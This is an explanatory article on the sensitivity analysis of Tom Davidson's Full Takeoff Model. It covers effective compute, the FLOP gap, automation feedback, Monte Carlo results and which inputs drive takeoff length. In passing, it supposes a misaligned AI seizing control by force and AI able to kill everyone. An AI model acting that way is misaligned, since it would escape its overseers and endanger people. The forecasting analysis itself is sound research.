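# Sensitivity analysis of AI takeoff timelines: which inputs make takeoff fast or slow

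## What a takeoff model calculates and what it takes as inputs

*Takeoff* is the period in which the capability of artificial intelligence (AI), or its effect on the world, rises from one stated level to a much higher one. A takeoff model is a set of equations that estimates how long that period lasts. The lower level is usually AI that can do a sizeable share of human work, and the higher level is AI that can do all of it. Some writers instead measure from human-level AI to superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at practically every mental task. Sensitivity analysis measures how much each of a model's inputs changes its estimate.

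The most fully documented takeoff model is the Full Takeoff Model (FTM), a computer simulation of AI investment, research progress and automation. Tom Davidson designed it at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. Epoch AI, the research institute that coded the simulation, also built a website where anyone can change the inputs and see the results, which it describes in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. Davidson's full-length *Takeoff speeds report* gives several reasons why takeoff speed matters. A faster takeoff leaves less time to study systems that resemble dangerous ones before the dangerous ones exist. It also leaves less time for progress to spread, which makes it more likely that one company or state gains a decisive lead.

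### The two ends of the measurement

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) asked how many years would pass between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate 100% of them. Most of the words in that question have a technical meaning.

A cognitive task is any part of a job that a person could do remotely or that the human brain does. A plumber's diagnosis of a leak and choice of how to fix it both count, but the physical repair does not. Tasks are weighted by their economic value in 2020, measured by what people earned while doing them, so "20% of tasks" means tasks that accounted for 20% of that pay. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from the engineering and workflow changes needed to adopt the AI, and could finish both within a year if they made it a priority.

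Davidson defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can readily perform about 100% of cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. It could be a single system or a collection of narrower ones, though a collection fits the model better. AI can *perform* a task if one running copy can do it, but to *automate* the task there must also be enough computing power to run copies in place of everyone who now does the work. In the simulations, this distinction usually changes the result by less than a year, because computing power for running AI is seldom what holds automation back.

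Davidson describes the 20% starting point as fairly arbitrary. AI could reach 5% through one isolated success such as driverless cars, and by 50% it might already be transforming the economy. World output is about $100 trillion a year and roughly half of it goes to labour, so AI that could take over a fifth of that labour could add something like $10 trillion a year. The measure tracks what AI is able to do, whether or not anyone is using it.

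### Distance: effective compute and the gap

Training a modern AI model takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). The raw count is a poor guide to capability over time, because better algorithms achieve more with each operation. The FTM therefore uses *effective compute*, which is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the software, relative to 2020 algorithms. If 2025 software can do with one operation what took ten in 2020, a 2025 training run of 10²⁵ FLOP counts as 10²⁶ FLOP of effective compute.

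This unit depends on the strong assumption that some amount of computation, however large, would have been enough to train AGI with 2020 ideas, provided that experts had a few years to experiment and design the run. All later progress in algorithms is treated as reducing the computation needed. Davidson calls the amount needed with 2020 ideas the AGI training requirements, and his central guess is 10³⁶ operations. The assumption makes the model much simpler because it puts every future system on one scale, but a capability that depends on a wholly new kind of algorithm, or on training data that nobody has yet collected, has no natural place on that scale.

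AI that can do only 20% of cognitive tasks should take less effective compute to train than AI that can do all of them. Davidson's central guess for the 20% level is 10³² operations. The ratio between the two compute requirements is the *effective FLOP gap*, which represents how much harder the more capable AI is to build. Here the gap is 10,000-fold, or four orders of magnitude (OOMs, or factors of ten), and Davidson considers gaps from about 1 to about 8 OOMs plausible.

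### Speed: three growth rates added together

The gap is a distance. The speed is the rate at which effective compute grows in the world's largest training run, and that quantity is a product of three things:

effective compute = software efficiency × computation per dollar × dollars spent

When quantities multiply, their continuously compounded growth rates add. The speed is therefore the growth of software efficiency plus the growth of computation per dollar plus the growth of spending, and

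takeoff time ≈ gap in OOMs ÷ speed in OOMs per year

Dividing a growth rate by 2.3, the natural logarithm of ten, converts it to OOMs per year. The *Takeoff speeds report* gives an example in which spending grows at 30% a year and the other two factors at 40% each. The rates add up to 110%, or just under 0.5 OOMs a year, so a gap of 6 OOMs takes about 13 years to close.

For the baseline, Davidson uses a gap of 4 OOMs and an average speed of about 0.5 OOMs a year, which gives 8 years. Effective compute grows faster than this average at first, at about 0.7 OOMs a year, partly because developers can devote a rising share of the world's AI chips to a single training run. Once that share reaches its ceiling, growth drops to about 0.4 OOMs a year and has to come from better algorithms, better chips and more chips.

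The total time can be worked out by hand by adding the phases. Davidson puts growth in the share of chips at 72% a year, with room for about one OOM of growth, so the fast phase lasts roughly three years and covers about 2 OOMs. (Davidson also describes the share as growing threefold a year, but 72% is closer to a doubling, and the total of 0.7 OOMs fits the lower figure.) The remaining 2 OOMs take another five years at the slower pace, so a gap of 4 OOMs takes about eight years. A gap of 2 OOMs would fall entirely within the fast phase and take under three years. Halving the gap therefore cuts the time by well over half, so even in this simple calculation the result is not proportional to the inputs.

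Both paces are slower than the growth in the years before the model. Davidson's slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, put the growth of effective compute over the preceding decade at about 1 OOM a year, of which 0.5 came from spending, 0.1 from cheaper computation and 0.4 from algorithms. The baseline is lower because spending on one training run cannot outpace the supply of chips indefinitely, and because the *Takeoff speeds report* assumes that algorithms for training AGI improve at about half the rate researchers measured on a standard image-recognition test.

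### The wake-up in investment

Those growth rates apply once people have recognised AI's economic value. In 2023, annual investment in AI software and hardware was in the tens of billions of dollars, while Davidson thought that systems short of AGI could raise world output by tens of trillions. That gap should close once governments, large companies and investors recognise it. The FTM models this recognition as a single moment called "wake-up", after which money and people flow into AI faster. In the main text, wake-up occurs when AI can readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks, but a footnote in the Open Philanthropy edition gives 3%.

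The table lists the main inputs that this section has introduced, together with the assumptions about research that the simulation adds.

| Input | What it states | Davidson's best guess |
|---|---|---|
| Training requirements | Effective compute to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks | 10³⁶ operations with 2020 algorithms |
| Effective FLOP gap | How much less it takes to reach 20% of tasks | 4 OOMs |
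| Growth of world spending on AI computation | Pace after wake-up | About 22% a year |
| Growth of human effort in software research | Pace before and after wake-up | About 20%, then 25% a year |
| Growth of human effort and equipment in hardware research | Pace before and after wake-up | About 4%, then 17% a year |
| Returns to software research (*r*) | Doublings of software efficiency for each doubling of cumulative research | About 1.25 |
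| Returns to hardware research | Doublings of computation per dollar for each doubling of cumulative research | About 5 |

Two more inputs determine how much progress extra effort produces. The *parallelisation penalty* is the progress lost when more researchers work at once. For example, ten people achieve more in ten years than a hundred people achieve in one. *Substitutability* is the extent to which more of one input can make up for a shortage of another, for example, how much abundant AI labour on some tasks can offset limited human labour on the few tasks that only people can do.

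The FTM simplifies investment by having it change at a single moment, called wake-up. It does not calculate what any company or government would gain from investing, and Davidson calls its investment assumptions "hacky". Real investment changes gradually, so anyone who uses the model has to decide which point in that change counts as wake-up.

### The loop inside the simulation

The speed depends on the distance already covered, because AI that can do part of the work of AI research speeds that research up. Dividing the distance by a single speed is therefore not enough, so the FTM steps forward through time and repeats the same calculation at each step.

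1. It multiplies software efficiency, computation per dollar and spending to get the effective compute of the largest training run so far.
2. It converts this number into the share of tasks that AI can perform. In the central scenario 10³² operations correspond to 20% and 10³⁶ to 100%, and the model interpolates between them. It also checks whether there is enough computing power to run the copies that would replace human workers.
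3. It divides people, physical capital and effective compute among three activities: the production of goods and services, hardware research and software research. AI does the tasks it can automate and people concentrate on the rest. A fixed share of tasks stays with machines and equipment or, in software research, with the physical computation that experiments use up.
4. Research output raises software efficiency and computation per dollar. Output of goods and services raises gross domestic product (GDP), and with it the money available for training. If GDP growth goes from 3% to 7% a year, spending on the largest training run grows four percentage points faster too.
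5. Better algorithms, better chips and more money make the next training run larger, and the calculation starts again.

In this loop, an increase in effective compute allows larger training runs, which produce AI that can do new tasks, and allows more copies of the AI to run on tasks it already does.

The loop begins to matter at about the start of the measured takeoff. The *Takeoff speeds report* shows that, in a simplified version of the model without bottlenecks, AI's contribution to the growth of software research input equals the share of tasks automated multiplied by the growth rate of effective compute. If effective compute grows at 100% a year, AI's contribution overtakes the 25% growth of human effort when AI does a quarter of the tasks. Bottlenecks would make this happen somewhat later.

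AI research may also be easier to automate than the economy at large, and the FTM gives it slightly lower training requirements. In a companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson supposes that when AI could automate 20% of tasks in the general economy, it will have automated between 20% and 40% of the tasks in AI research. Automating 20% would make that research about 1.3 times as fast and automating 40% about 1.8 times as fast, and this early difference in speed compounds.

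### From eight years to three

Davidson built up the estimate in stages, and the answer moved a good deal on the way.

| Version of the calculation | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|
| Distance over speed, human investment only | About 8 years |
| FTM with investment modelled in more detail, still without automation | About 12 years |
| FTM with automation, all inputs at their best guesses | About 5 years |
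| Median of many FTM runs with random inputs | About 3 years |

The increase from 8 to 12 years comes from frictions in the FTM that the hand calculation leaves out. These include the parallelisation penalty, the time needed to turn a new chip design into a large stock of working chips, and worsening returns to research as hardware and software approach their ceilings. Davidson does not say how much each one adds to the total.

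Automation then cuts the time by a factor of about 2.5. Simulation produced that number, but a footnote in the Open Philanthropy edition derives nearly the same result in a few lines. Let *x* be the part of the gap that still lies ahead, so that *x* falls from 1 to 0. Without automation, suppose the crossing proceeds at a constant speed of 1; the final fraction *f* of the gap then takes *f* units of time. With automation, let the speed be 1/*x*, so that it rises as the remaining distance shrinks. A small step d*x* now takes *x* d*x* units of time, and the sum of those steps over the final fraction *f* is *f*²/2. The ratio of the two times is

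*f* ÷ (*f*²/2) = 2/*f*

Takeoff on Davidson's measure starts when AI can do 20% of tasks, which leaves *f* = 0.8, and 2/0.8 is 2.5.

The 1/*x* can be interpreted economically as the effect of automation on output. When a share *x* of tasks remains for people, output rises to at least 1/*x* times its old level. If AI takes over half of all tasks, for example, people can move to the other half and put twice as much work into each one, so output doubles. If AI takes over three quarters, output quadruples. The formula also makes takeoff accelerate, so the first half of the remaining distance takes three quarters of the time.

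The close match with the simulation is partly luck. The derivation assumes that AI takes over tasks evenly across the gap. It leaves out the growing difficulty of research, which would slow the crossing, and the possibility that AI does its share of the tasks in far greater volume than people did, which would speed it up. The derivation gives a factor of 2.5 for a gap of any width, but in the full model diminishing returns have more time to slow progress when the gap is wide. The factor therefore only roughly explains why automation matters this much at this particular setting.

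The last step in the table replaces single best guesses with ranges, using a *Monte Carlo analysis*, which runs a model many times with inputs drawn at random from stated distributions. Low training requirements rule out a large gap, so the median gap in these runs falls to 3.3 OOMs and the median takeoff to about 4 years. Including the possibility that AI research is easier to automate than other work lowers the median takeoff to about 3 years. The exact figure depends on the version of the model. Davidson reports 2.9 years, while the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* on the accompanying website gives 3.6.

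### Where the model came from, and what remains of it

The FTM joins two lines of work. One is the biological anchors framework from Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). TAI means "transformative AI", or AI that speeds up economic growth roughly tenfold. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system from comparisons with biological quantities, such as the computation a human brain performs. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains that Cotra spread probability across several of these comparisons and reserved 10% for the chance that all of them were far too low. In Cotra's forecast, better algorithms steadily reduce the computation required while training runs steadily grow, and transformative AI arrives when the two meet. Based on figures in *Takeoff speeds report*, Cotra's growth rates would cross a gap of 4 OOMs in 11 to 15 years.

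The other line is growth economics. Davidson replaced Cotra's steady trends with semi-endogenous growth models, in which progress depends on research effort and each further improvement takes more of it. Davidson also treated production as a set of tasks that machines take over one by one, an idea from work on automation by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. These changes moved the median date for AGI from 2053 to 2043, even though Davidson kept Cotra's distribution of training requirements.

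Those dates are now outdated. The FTM starts from the world of 2022, when, by Davidson's estimate, AI could readily automate less than 1% of cognitive tasks and wake-up had not yet happened. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander judged that the premises of Cotra's forecast had held up impressively but that its conclusion was about twenty years too late. The FTM's structure is less dated than its forecasts, because a gap, a speed and a loop between them still describe the problem. A user who thinks that the gap is narrower or research faster than Davidson supposed can change the number and rerun the model.

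Many of a takeoff model's inputs are rough guesses. The *Takeoff speeds report* describes its estimates of investment growth and research returns as "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data". A model built on such guesses cannot establish how long takeoff will last, but it can show which guesses most affect the result, and therefore where better evidence would be useful. The simplest way to find out is *one-at-a-time analysis*, which varies a single input across its range while holding the others at their best guesses. Monte Carlo analysis varies the inputs together.

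In *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* Davidson divides a median gap of 3.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs) by a speed of 1.3 OOMs a year to get a takeoff of about 3 years. Aggressive values, which make takeoff fast, are a gap of 1 OOM and a speed of 2 OOMs a year, giving half a year. Conservative values of 8 OOMs and 0.5 OOMs a year give 16 years. The longest takeoff is therefore 32 times the shortest, with the gap contributing a factor of eight and the speed a factor of four.

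## Choosing the outcome and varying one input at a time

Analysts need to settle on one measure of takeoff before varying any input, because an input can matter greatly for one measure and hardly at all for another. The measures in use differ in their start and end points, and in whether they track AI's capabilities or its effects on the world.

### Capability and impact

Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* distinguishes two kinds of takeoff. *Capability takeoff* is the time AI takes to improve from one level of ability to a much higher one. *Impact takeoff* is the time AI's effect on the world takes to grow from significant to transformative, meaning a change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution.

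Capability takeoff can be faster or slower than impact takeoff. A fast capability takeoff leads to a slow impact takeoff if regulation and safety concerns keep capable AI out of the economy and those barriers come down gradually over decades. If organisations adopt advanced AI with less delay than they adopted weaker AI, impact grows faster than capability. In Davidson's extreme case, regulation holds AI's economic effect near zero until a misaligned system, meaning one with goals its makers did not intend, takes control by force.

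Davidson thinks impact takeoff is probably more important than capability takeoff but trusts forecasts of capability more. Forecasting impact requires a capability forecast and assumptions about how much regulation, missing equipment and the work of fitting AI into existing jobs will hold impact back. Those assumptions may need to differ by field. For example, a lack of equipment might slow technological progress in general without preventing the owner of AGI from gaining a large military advantage. But there is no straightforward way to observe capability measures, and Davidson admits some risk that they involve "made-up concepts" taken from a growth model.

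Some measures start with an impact and end with a capability. One runs from the moment AI actually adds $10 trillion a year to world output until AI could kill everyone if it wanted to. Slow adoption delays the start of that interval but not the end, so in the summary that Open Philanthropy published, Davidson expects it to be many years shorter than the FTM predicts and "plausibly negative", meaning the dangerous capability would come before the economic effect.

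### The measures in use

The FTM's main measure runs from 20% to 100% of the economy's cognitive tasks, weighted by 2020 pay. The choice of year is partly arbitrary, because a task's share of the economy tends to fall once machines make it cheap. David Schneider-Joseph, in his review of Davidson's work, *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, gives machine translation as a possible example and suggests repeating the analysis with weights from 2000 or 2010 to see how much the choice matters.

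The FTM also reports the same interval for AI research tasks alone, meaning research on software and chips. Another capability measure uses *cognitive output* instead of percentages of tasks. Cognitive output is the progress that people and AI make together in a given time, expressed as the number of remote human workers needed to match it. The interval runs from when new AI has doubled this output to when AI has multiplied it by ten. Until AGI arrives, people and AI depend on each other's work, so nobody can cleanly separate their contributions. This measure avoids the problem by comparing the combined output with what people would have produced without the new systems.

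Davidson measures impact by the time it takes annual growth in world output to rise from 5% to 20%. Recent growth has been about 3%, and the five-year average last exceeded 5% in 1974, so sustained growth at that rate would be a clear sign of something unusual. Rebounds from wars or disasters do not count. At 20%, Davidson expects people to be struggling to keep up with events. Statisticians already measure world output, but it can stop tracking capability. Building houses takes materials and machines however much thinking is available, so going from 100 billion AGIs to a trillion might raise output by much less than a factor of two. Output may also rise too late to serve as a warning, since dangerous capabilities could exist long before they affect economic statistics.

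Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Davidson turns this into a ratio by dividing each doubling time by the next. If output doubles in 24 years, then in 8, then in 2, then in 1, the ratios are 3, 4 and 2. Davidson calls a ratio of 4 or more fast and a ratio of 2 or less slow.

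For comparison, world output doubled four times between 1100 and 1913, with ratios between 2 and 3, and the five doublings since then all had ratios below 2. The research group AI Impacts found that the ratio may have exceeded 4 around the agricultural revolution. Davidson's best guess for AI is a couple of ratios of 3 or 4, followed by ratios slightly below 2, and a more than 20% chance that one ratio exceeds 8. The ratio measures how abruptly growth speeds up, not how many years it takes, so doubling times of 8, 4, 2 and 1 years count as slow by this test even though they multiply world output by sixteen in 15 years.

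In the classic definition, from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), takeoff is the interval from human-level AI to superintelligence. Davidson expects that interval to last less than a year, because human effort already doubles the efficiency of AI software roughly once a year and AGI would multiply the labour behind it more than tenfold. But Davidson concentrates on the years before AGI because he thinks the main disagreement about takeoff speed is over how long AI will take to go from hugely useful but below human level to matching people.

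Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, argues that "AGI" and "superintelligence" are vague terms. People who expect AGI within a year or two tend to mean something relatively mild by it, which makes the takeoff they expect look longer than it would under a stricter definition. Two forecasters could agree about every future event and still report different takeoff lengths because they measure from different starting points.

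Cotra prefers to measure progress in physical technology. If AI became able in 2028 to do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials, industrial chemistry, robotics and spacecraft, Cotra asks how many years of progress those fields would then make in each calendar year. A year of progress here means the average yearly advance in those fields over roughly the last 20 years.

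On the fast view that Cotra describes, AI improves itself for some months while physical technology changes little, and the resulting systems then achieve centuries of progress in months, weeks or even days. On the slow view, AI has to automate the physical side of its own production before the feedback becomes strong. Progress is then more gradual, and signs of it appear in the physical world before AI can do all of science. Even so, the world becomes unrecognisable within years. Cotra suspects that most people who doubt AI's extreme risks expect no takeoff at all, and think AI will only speed up research somewhat or help enough to prevent stagnation. The yardstick separates these views well, but it measures impact, so in the fast scenario a capability takeoff would be largely over before the yardstick registered it.

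### Several speeds from one set of runs

The FTM reports several of these measures for the same 10,000 simulated futures, so different inputs don't explain why the measures differ. The table gives the results in years.

| Measure | One run in ten is shorter than | Median | One run in ten is longer than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% to 100% of tasks in the economy | 0.8 | 2.9 | 12.5 |
| 20% to 100% of tasks in AI research | 1.6 | 4.3 | 14.6 |
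| AI doubles cognitive output, then multiplies it by ten | 0.7 | 2.1 | 8.6 |
| Growth of world output from 5% to 20% a year | 0.7 | 2.4 | 12.2 |

The median time from 20% to full automation is longest for AI research, mainly because AI research reaches 20% earlier. In many runs, AI research is much easier to automate than other work, so AI has already taken over most research tasks by the time it can do 20% of the tasks in the economy. The median date for 20% automation is about a year and a half earlier in AI research than in the economy, while the median dates for full automation are only months apart.

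The median of 2.4 years for world output needs more caution than the others. The FTM has no delay between developing an AI system and using it, so this figure describes how quickly growth could accelerate if organisations adopted AI immediately. Davidson thinks the model's growth rates are too high for the same reason.

The choice of measure also changes how sensitive takeoff length is to an input. When Davidson lowered the median training requirement from about 10³⁶ operations to about 10³¹, the median takeoff for automating the economy fell from 2.9 to 1.7 years, or about 40%. For automating AI research, it fell only from 4.3 to 3.7 years, or 14%.

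### The ranking of seven inputs

The code that produces the ranking is public, and the instructions for Epoch AI's *Full Takeoff Model* explain the procedure. The program sets one input at a time to its conservative and aggressive values, then sorts the inputs by the difference in takeoff length between the two.

The method is easy to follow and needs few runs. Seven inputs take 15 runs, one with every input at its best guess and two more for each input. Trying every combination of three settings would take 2,187. Because only one input changes at a time, any change in the result must come from that input. Readers can repeat the experiment in the online version of the model.

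From the results, Davidson concluded that these inputs matter most for takeoff speed, in this order:

1. Training requirements for AI that can do every cognitive task.
2. The effective FLOP gap between AI that can do 20% of tasks and AI that can do all of them.
3. The parallelisation penalty for adding researchers.
4. Returns to software research.
5. The relative ease of automating AI research, compared with the cognitive tasks of the general economy.
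6. The bottleneck from unautomated tasks, which limits how much AI speeds up research while people still have to do part of the work.
7. The scope for trading training for running time, which is how far developers can reduce the training needed for full automation by letting AI think for longer.

The fifth input is included because of the choice of outcome. According to Davidson, making AI research easier to automate speeds up takeoff in the general economy but not in AI research itself.

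Returns to hardware research and the growth rates of investment are not among the seven, although both directly affect the speed of takeoff. They could be missing because the FTM responds weakly to them, or because Davidson was fairly confident about their values and gave them narrow ranges, and a ranking alone can't show which.

### Response multiplied by range

The calculation in the table shows how the two get mixed together. It starts from the gap and speed in Davidson's slides, varies one at a time, and then makes two small changes to the set-up.

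| What varies | What stays fixed | Shortest takeoff (years) | Longest takeoff (years) | Difference (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap, from 1 to 8 OOMs | Speed of 1.3 OOMs a year | 0.77 | 6.15 | 5.38 |
| Speed, from 2 to 0.5 OOMs a year | Gap of 3.5 OOMs | 1.75 | 7.00 | 5.25 |
| Gap, from 2 to 5 OOMs | Speed of 1.3 OOMs a year | 1.54 | 3.85 | 2.31 |
| Speed, from 2 to 0.5 OOMs a year | Gap of 4 OOMs | 2.00 | 8.00 | 6.00 |

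With the original ranges, the gap ranks first by a narrow margin. The model adds 0.77 years for each additional OOM, and the range is 7 OOMs wide, which gives a total of 5.38 years.

If new evidence narrowed the range for the gap to between 2 and 5 OOMs, the difference would shrink to 2.31 years and the gap would rank well below speed, although each OOM would still add 0.77 years. Such a narrowing is plausible, since Davidson already finds values below about 2 or much above 5 hard to reconcile with some of the evidence.

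A high rank therefore identifies an input for which better evidence would narrow the forecast. It is a poor guide to which input would be most effective to change. For example, a government that wanted to slow takeoff by limiting spending growth would need to know how strongly takeoff responds to spending. Davidson's uncertainty in 2023 about that growth would not change the limit's effect.

The width of a range is a judgement, and the FTM's documents differ on what its ends mean. Epoch AI's instructions describe the conservative and aggressive values as the 5th and 95th percentiles of a distribution, which leaves a one-in-ten chance that the truth lies outside them. In Davidson's summary, they are hard limits in the Monte Carlo runs, except for training requirements, which have their own distribution. Someone who thinks of the ends as hard limits should choose a wider range than someone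 who thinks of them as percentiles, and that difference alone could change the order of the inputs.

### What holding the other inputs fixed leaves out

The last row of the table shows a different weakness. Davidson's slides use a gap of 3.5 OOMs and the written work uses 4. With 4 as the default, varying the speed makes a difference of 6 years, and speed ranks first. Only the value at which the gap is held fixed has changed, not the equation or the range of either input.

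Schneider-Joseph objected to the FTM's ranking on the grounds that if one input's effect depends on the values of the others, measuring it only at their defaults can mislead. The review also shows that a default can leave a factor out of the model. In the version Schneider-Joseph examined, the tradeoff between training and running time was switched off, even though the results were very sensitive to it. Davidson estimates that switching it on brings the best-guess date of AGI forward by about five years. With it switched off, an analysis measures the effect of every other input under the assumption that AI gains nothing from thinking for longer.

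One-at-a-time analysis also misses *interactions*, where changing two inputs together has a different effect from the sum of changing each alone. In the slides' calculation, raising the gap to 8 OOMs adds about 3.5 years to the central estimate of 2.7, and lowering the speed to 0.5 OOMs a year adds about 4.3. Adding both effects to the central estimate gives a takeoff of 10.5 years, but changing both inputs together gives 8 divided by 0.5, or 16 years. The sum is therefore 5.5 years too low, about a third of the 16-year total.

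That interaction is easy to correct, because the equation is a simple division and the proportional changes multiply. The FTM's interactions are harder to predict because the model contains feedback. A formula in Open Philanthropy's summary illustrates this with the fifth and sixth inputs in the ranking. Suppose AI has automated either 20% or 40% of the tasks in AI research. If extra AI labour on those tasks cannot make up for scarce human labour on the others, research goes 1.25 times as fast with 20% automation and 1.67 times as fast with 40%, so the additional automation raises the speed by a third. With the bottleneck at Davidson's best guess and unlimited AI labour, the figures are 1.95 and 4.63, so the same additional automation makes research about 2.4 times as fast. The benefit of making AI research easier to automate therefore depends heavily on how strong the bottleneck is.

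The effect of changing one input depends on which other quantities the model holds fixed. The FTM has no separate input for the compute needed to reach 20% of tasks, and instead calculates it by dividing the requirements for full automation by the gap. If the training requirements for full automation rise a hundredfold, from 10³⁶ to 10³⁸ operations, while the gap stays at 4 OOMs, the 20% level also rises, from 10³² to 10³⁴. At 0.5 OOMs a year, crossing the gap still takes 8 years. If the 20% level stays at 10³² instead, the gap grows to 6 OOMs and takes 12 years to cross.

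With the gap fixed, the top-ranked input must therefore affect takeoff by changing how quickly AI crosses it. Davidson's main explanation is that low training requirements leave developers more room to increase the share of the world's AI chips used in a single training run. If AGI is hard to train, they will have already made much of that increase before AI reaches the 20% level.

A fixed gap can also produce scenarios that contradict the facts. With training requirements of 10²⁸ operations and a gap of 4 OOMs, AI could do 20% of cognitive tasks after a training run of 10²⁴ operations. The largest run by 2022 had already used about 3 × 10²⁴, and Davidson judged that AI could then automate less than 1% of tasks. Davidson's Monte Carlo analysis redraws the other inputs when a combination implies too much automation at the start, but varying one input at a time includes no such check.

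Schneider-Joseph proposed several ways to improve the analysis. One is to average an input's effect over many settings of the other inputs. Another is to test inputs in pairs, which would mean 21 pairs for the seven inputs in the ranking. A third is to calculate how strongly each input correlates with takeoff length across the Monte Carlo runs.

The average estimates what would happen if one input changed and nothing else did, while a correlation also includes the effects of anything that tends to change along with that input. Davidson assumes, for instance, that higher training requirements tend to go with a wider gap, so the correlation for training requirements would include some of the gap's effect. A correlation is therefore useful for deciding how far to revise a forecast after learning one input's true value, but misleading about what causes a long takeoff.

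Epoch AI, which ran the analysis, calls it "superficial" and considers the Monte Carlo results a better summary of the scenarios plausible under the model. That is fair for the exact order of the seven inputs, because the order depends on the defaults, the ranges and the measure of takeoff. The ranking is more useful as a list of inputs to investigate further.

### Why a faster takeoff can mean a later AGI

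"Aggressive" refers only to the length of takeoff. An aggressive value can delay the arrival of AGI, and the gap is the clearest example.

Suppose training AGI takes 10³⁶ operations and the largest training run so far is equivalent to 10²⁸. Effective compute grows by 0.5 OOMs a year until AI can do 20% of tasks and then, with AI's help, by 1.25 OOMs a year. These are round numbers for illustration, but the 2.5-fold speedup matches what Davidson's simulations gave for automation.

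| | Gap of 4 OOMs | Gap of 2 OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| Effective compute at which AI can do 20% of tasks | 10³² | 10³⁴ |
| Time until then | 8 years | 12 years |
| Length of takeoff | 3.2 years | 1.6 years |
| Time until AGI | 11.2 years | 13.6 years |

Narrowing the gap halves the length of takeoff but delays AGI by 2.4 years. With the difficulty of AGI fixed, a narrow gap means that the less capable systems are almost as hard to build as AGI itself. They therefore arrive later and speed up less of the research leading to AGI than they would with a wide gap.

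Other inputs move both results in the same direction. Higher returns to software research, for example, speed up progress before and during takeoff, so they bring AGI forward and shorten takeoff. Schneider-Joseph found the gap's effect counter-intuitive, so he recommended a reminder wherever Davidson compares aggressive and conservative scenarios. Setting every input to its aggressive value gives a very short takeoff, but AGI would come even sooner if the gap were wider.

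## Training requirements and the gap between partial and full automation

Davidson's ranking begins with training requirements and the effective FLOP gap. The gap is the last part of the training requirement, so a low requirement limits how wide the gap can be.

The central requirement of 10³⁶ operations is ten times Cotra's median for transformative AI, which was 10³⁵. Davidson made this adjustment in the *Takeoff speeds report* because AGI is harder to build. Both numbers are very uncertain, largely because of *horizon length*, which is roughly how much work a model must do before its developers can tell whether a change has improved it. Training takes far more computation if each piece of feedback requires months of work rather than a few seconds. Cotra's estimates from existing neural networks have medians between about 10³¹ operations for short horizons and 10³⁸ for long ones.

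### Why a low requirement shortens takeoff

A low training requirement limits the size of the gap. The largest training run by 2022 used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations and fell far short of the 20% level, so if AGI takes 10³⁶ operations, the gap must be smaller than 11.5 OOMs. Davidson thought that even a run 300 times larger, at 10²⁷ operations, would fall short of 20%, which lowers the limit to 9 OOMs. If AGI takes only 10³⁰ operations, the same assumption limits the gap to 3 OOMs. Davidson's best guess for the gap is therefore 2 to 3 OOMs if the requirement is 10³⁰ operations, and 5 to 6 if it is 10³⁸ or more.

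A low requirement also leaves developers more room to increase the share of the world's AI chips used in a single training run. According to Open Philanthropy's summary, Davidson estimated in 2023 that this share could still grow by 3 to 4 orders of magnitude, but that only 1 or 2 would remain by 2030 as training runs took up more of the supply.

The table separates the two effects and gives the length of takeoff in years. It uses Davidson's growth rates without automation, which are 0.7 OOMs a year while the share is rising and 0.4 afterwards.

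| Room left to raise the share of chips | Gap of 2 OOMs | Gap of 4 OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| Tenfold | 2.9 | 7.6 |
| A hundredfold | 2.9 | 5.7 |

Any extra room to scale up shortens takeoff when the gap is 4 OOMs, but when the gap is 2 OOMs, takeoff ends before developers have scaled up even tenfold, so room beyond that makes no difference. A low training requirement tends to move a forecast down and to the left in this table, from 10 years towards 3.

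Leading developers now have less room to grow by taking a larger share of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20–30% of it in 2025, so even if they took over every AI chip in the world, their share would grow only three- to fivefold. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* also counts the AI labs within Google and Meta, and puts the total at probably under half. It warns that growth in the leading developers' compute could slow once they can no longer increase their share, unless the world builds computing capacity faster. These figures cover all the companies' computing, including experiments and serving customers. A single training run uses only part of this, so a developer could still enlarge one by moving chips from other work.

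### The two simulations

According to Epoch AI, the FTM's two Monte Carlo simulations differ only in the distribution of training requirements, which has a median of about 10³⁶ operations in one and about 10³¹ in the other. The table gives the takeoff length in years for each simulation, both for the whole economy and for AI research.

| Share of runs with a shorter takeoff | Economy, 10³⁶ | Economy, 10³¹ | AI research, 10³⁶ | AI research, 10³¹ |
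|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 20% | 1.2 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 50% | 2.9 | 1.7 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| 80% | 7.6 | 3.9 | 9.6 | 6.4 |
| 90% | 12.5 | 6.1 | 14.6 | 9.1 |

The lower requirement mostly removes long takeoffs. In the economy, the 90th percentile falls from 12.5 to 6.1 years, while the 10th falls by only a few months. This is as expected, because a limit on the gap rules out wide gaps and leaves narrow ones unchanged. In AI research, the fastest takeoffs do not get faster, possibly because AGI with a very low requirement would arrive when there was less computing power to run copies of it, so it would speed up research less.

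The training requirement affects the date of AGI far more than the length of takeoff. Lowering its median by 5 orders of magnitude brings the median date of full automation forward by almost ten years, from 2043 to 2034, but shortens the median takeoff by 1.2 years.

The table probably understates the difference at the slow end because it includes only runs that reach full automation before 2100. This leaves out more of the slowest futures from the high-requirement case. At least a tenth of the runs in the 10³⁶ simulation miss the cutoff, compared with fewer than a tenth in the 10³¹ simulation.

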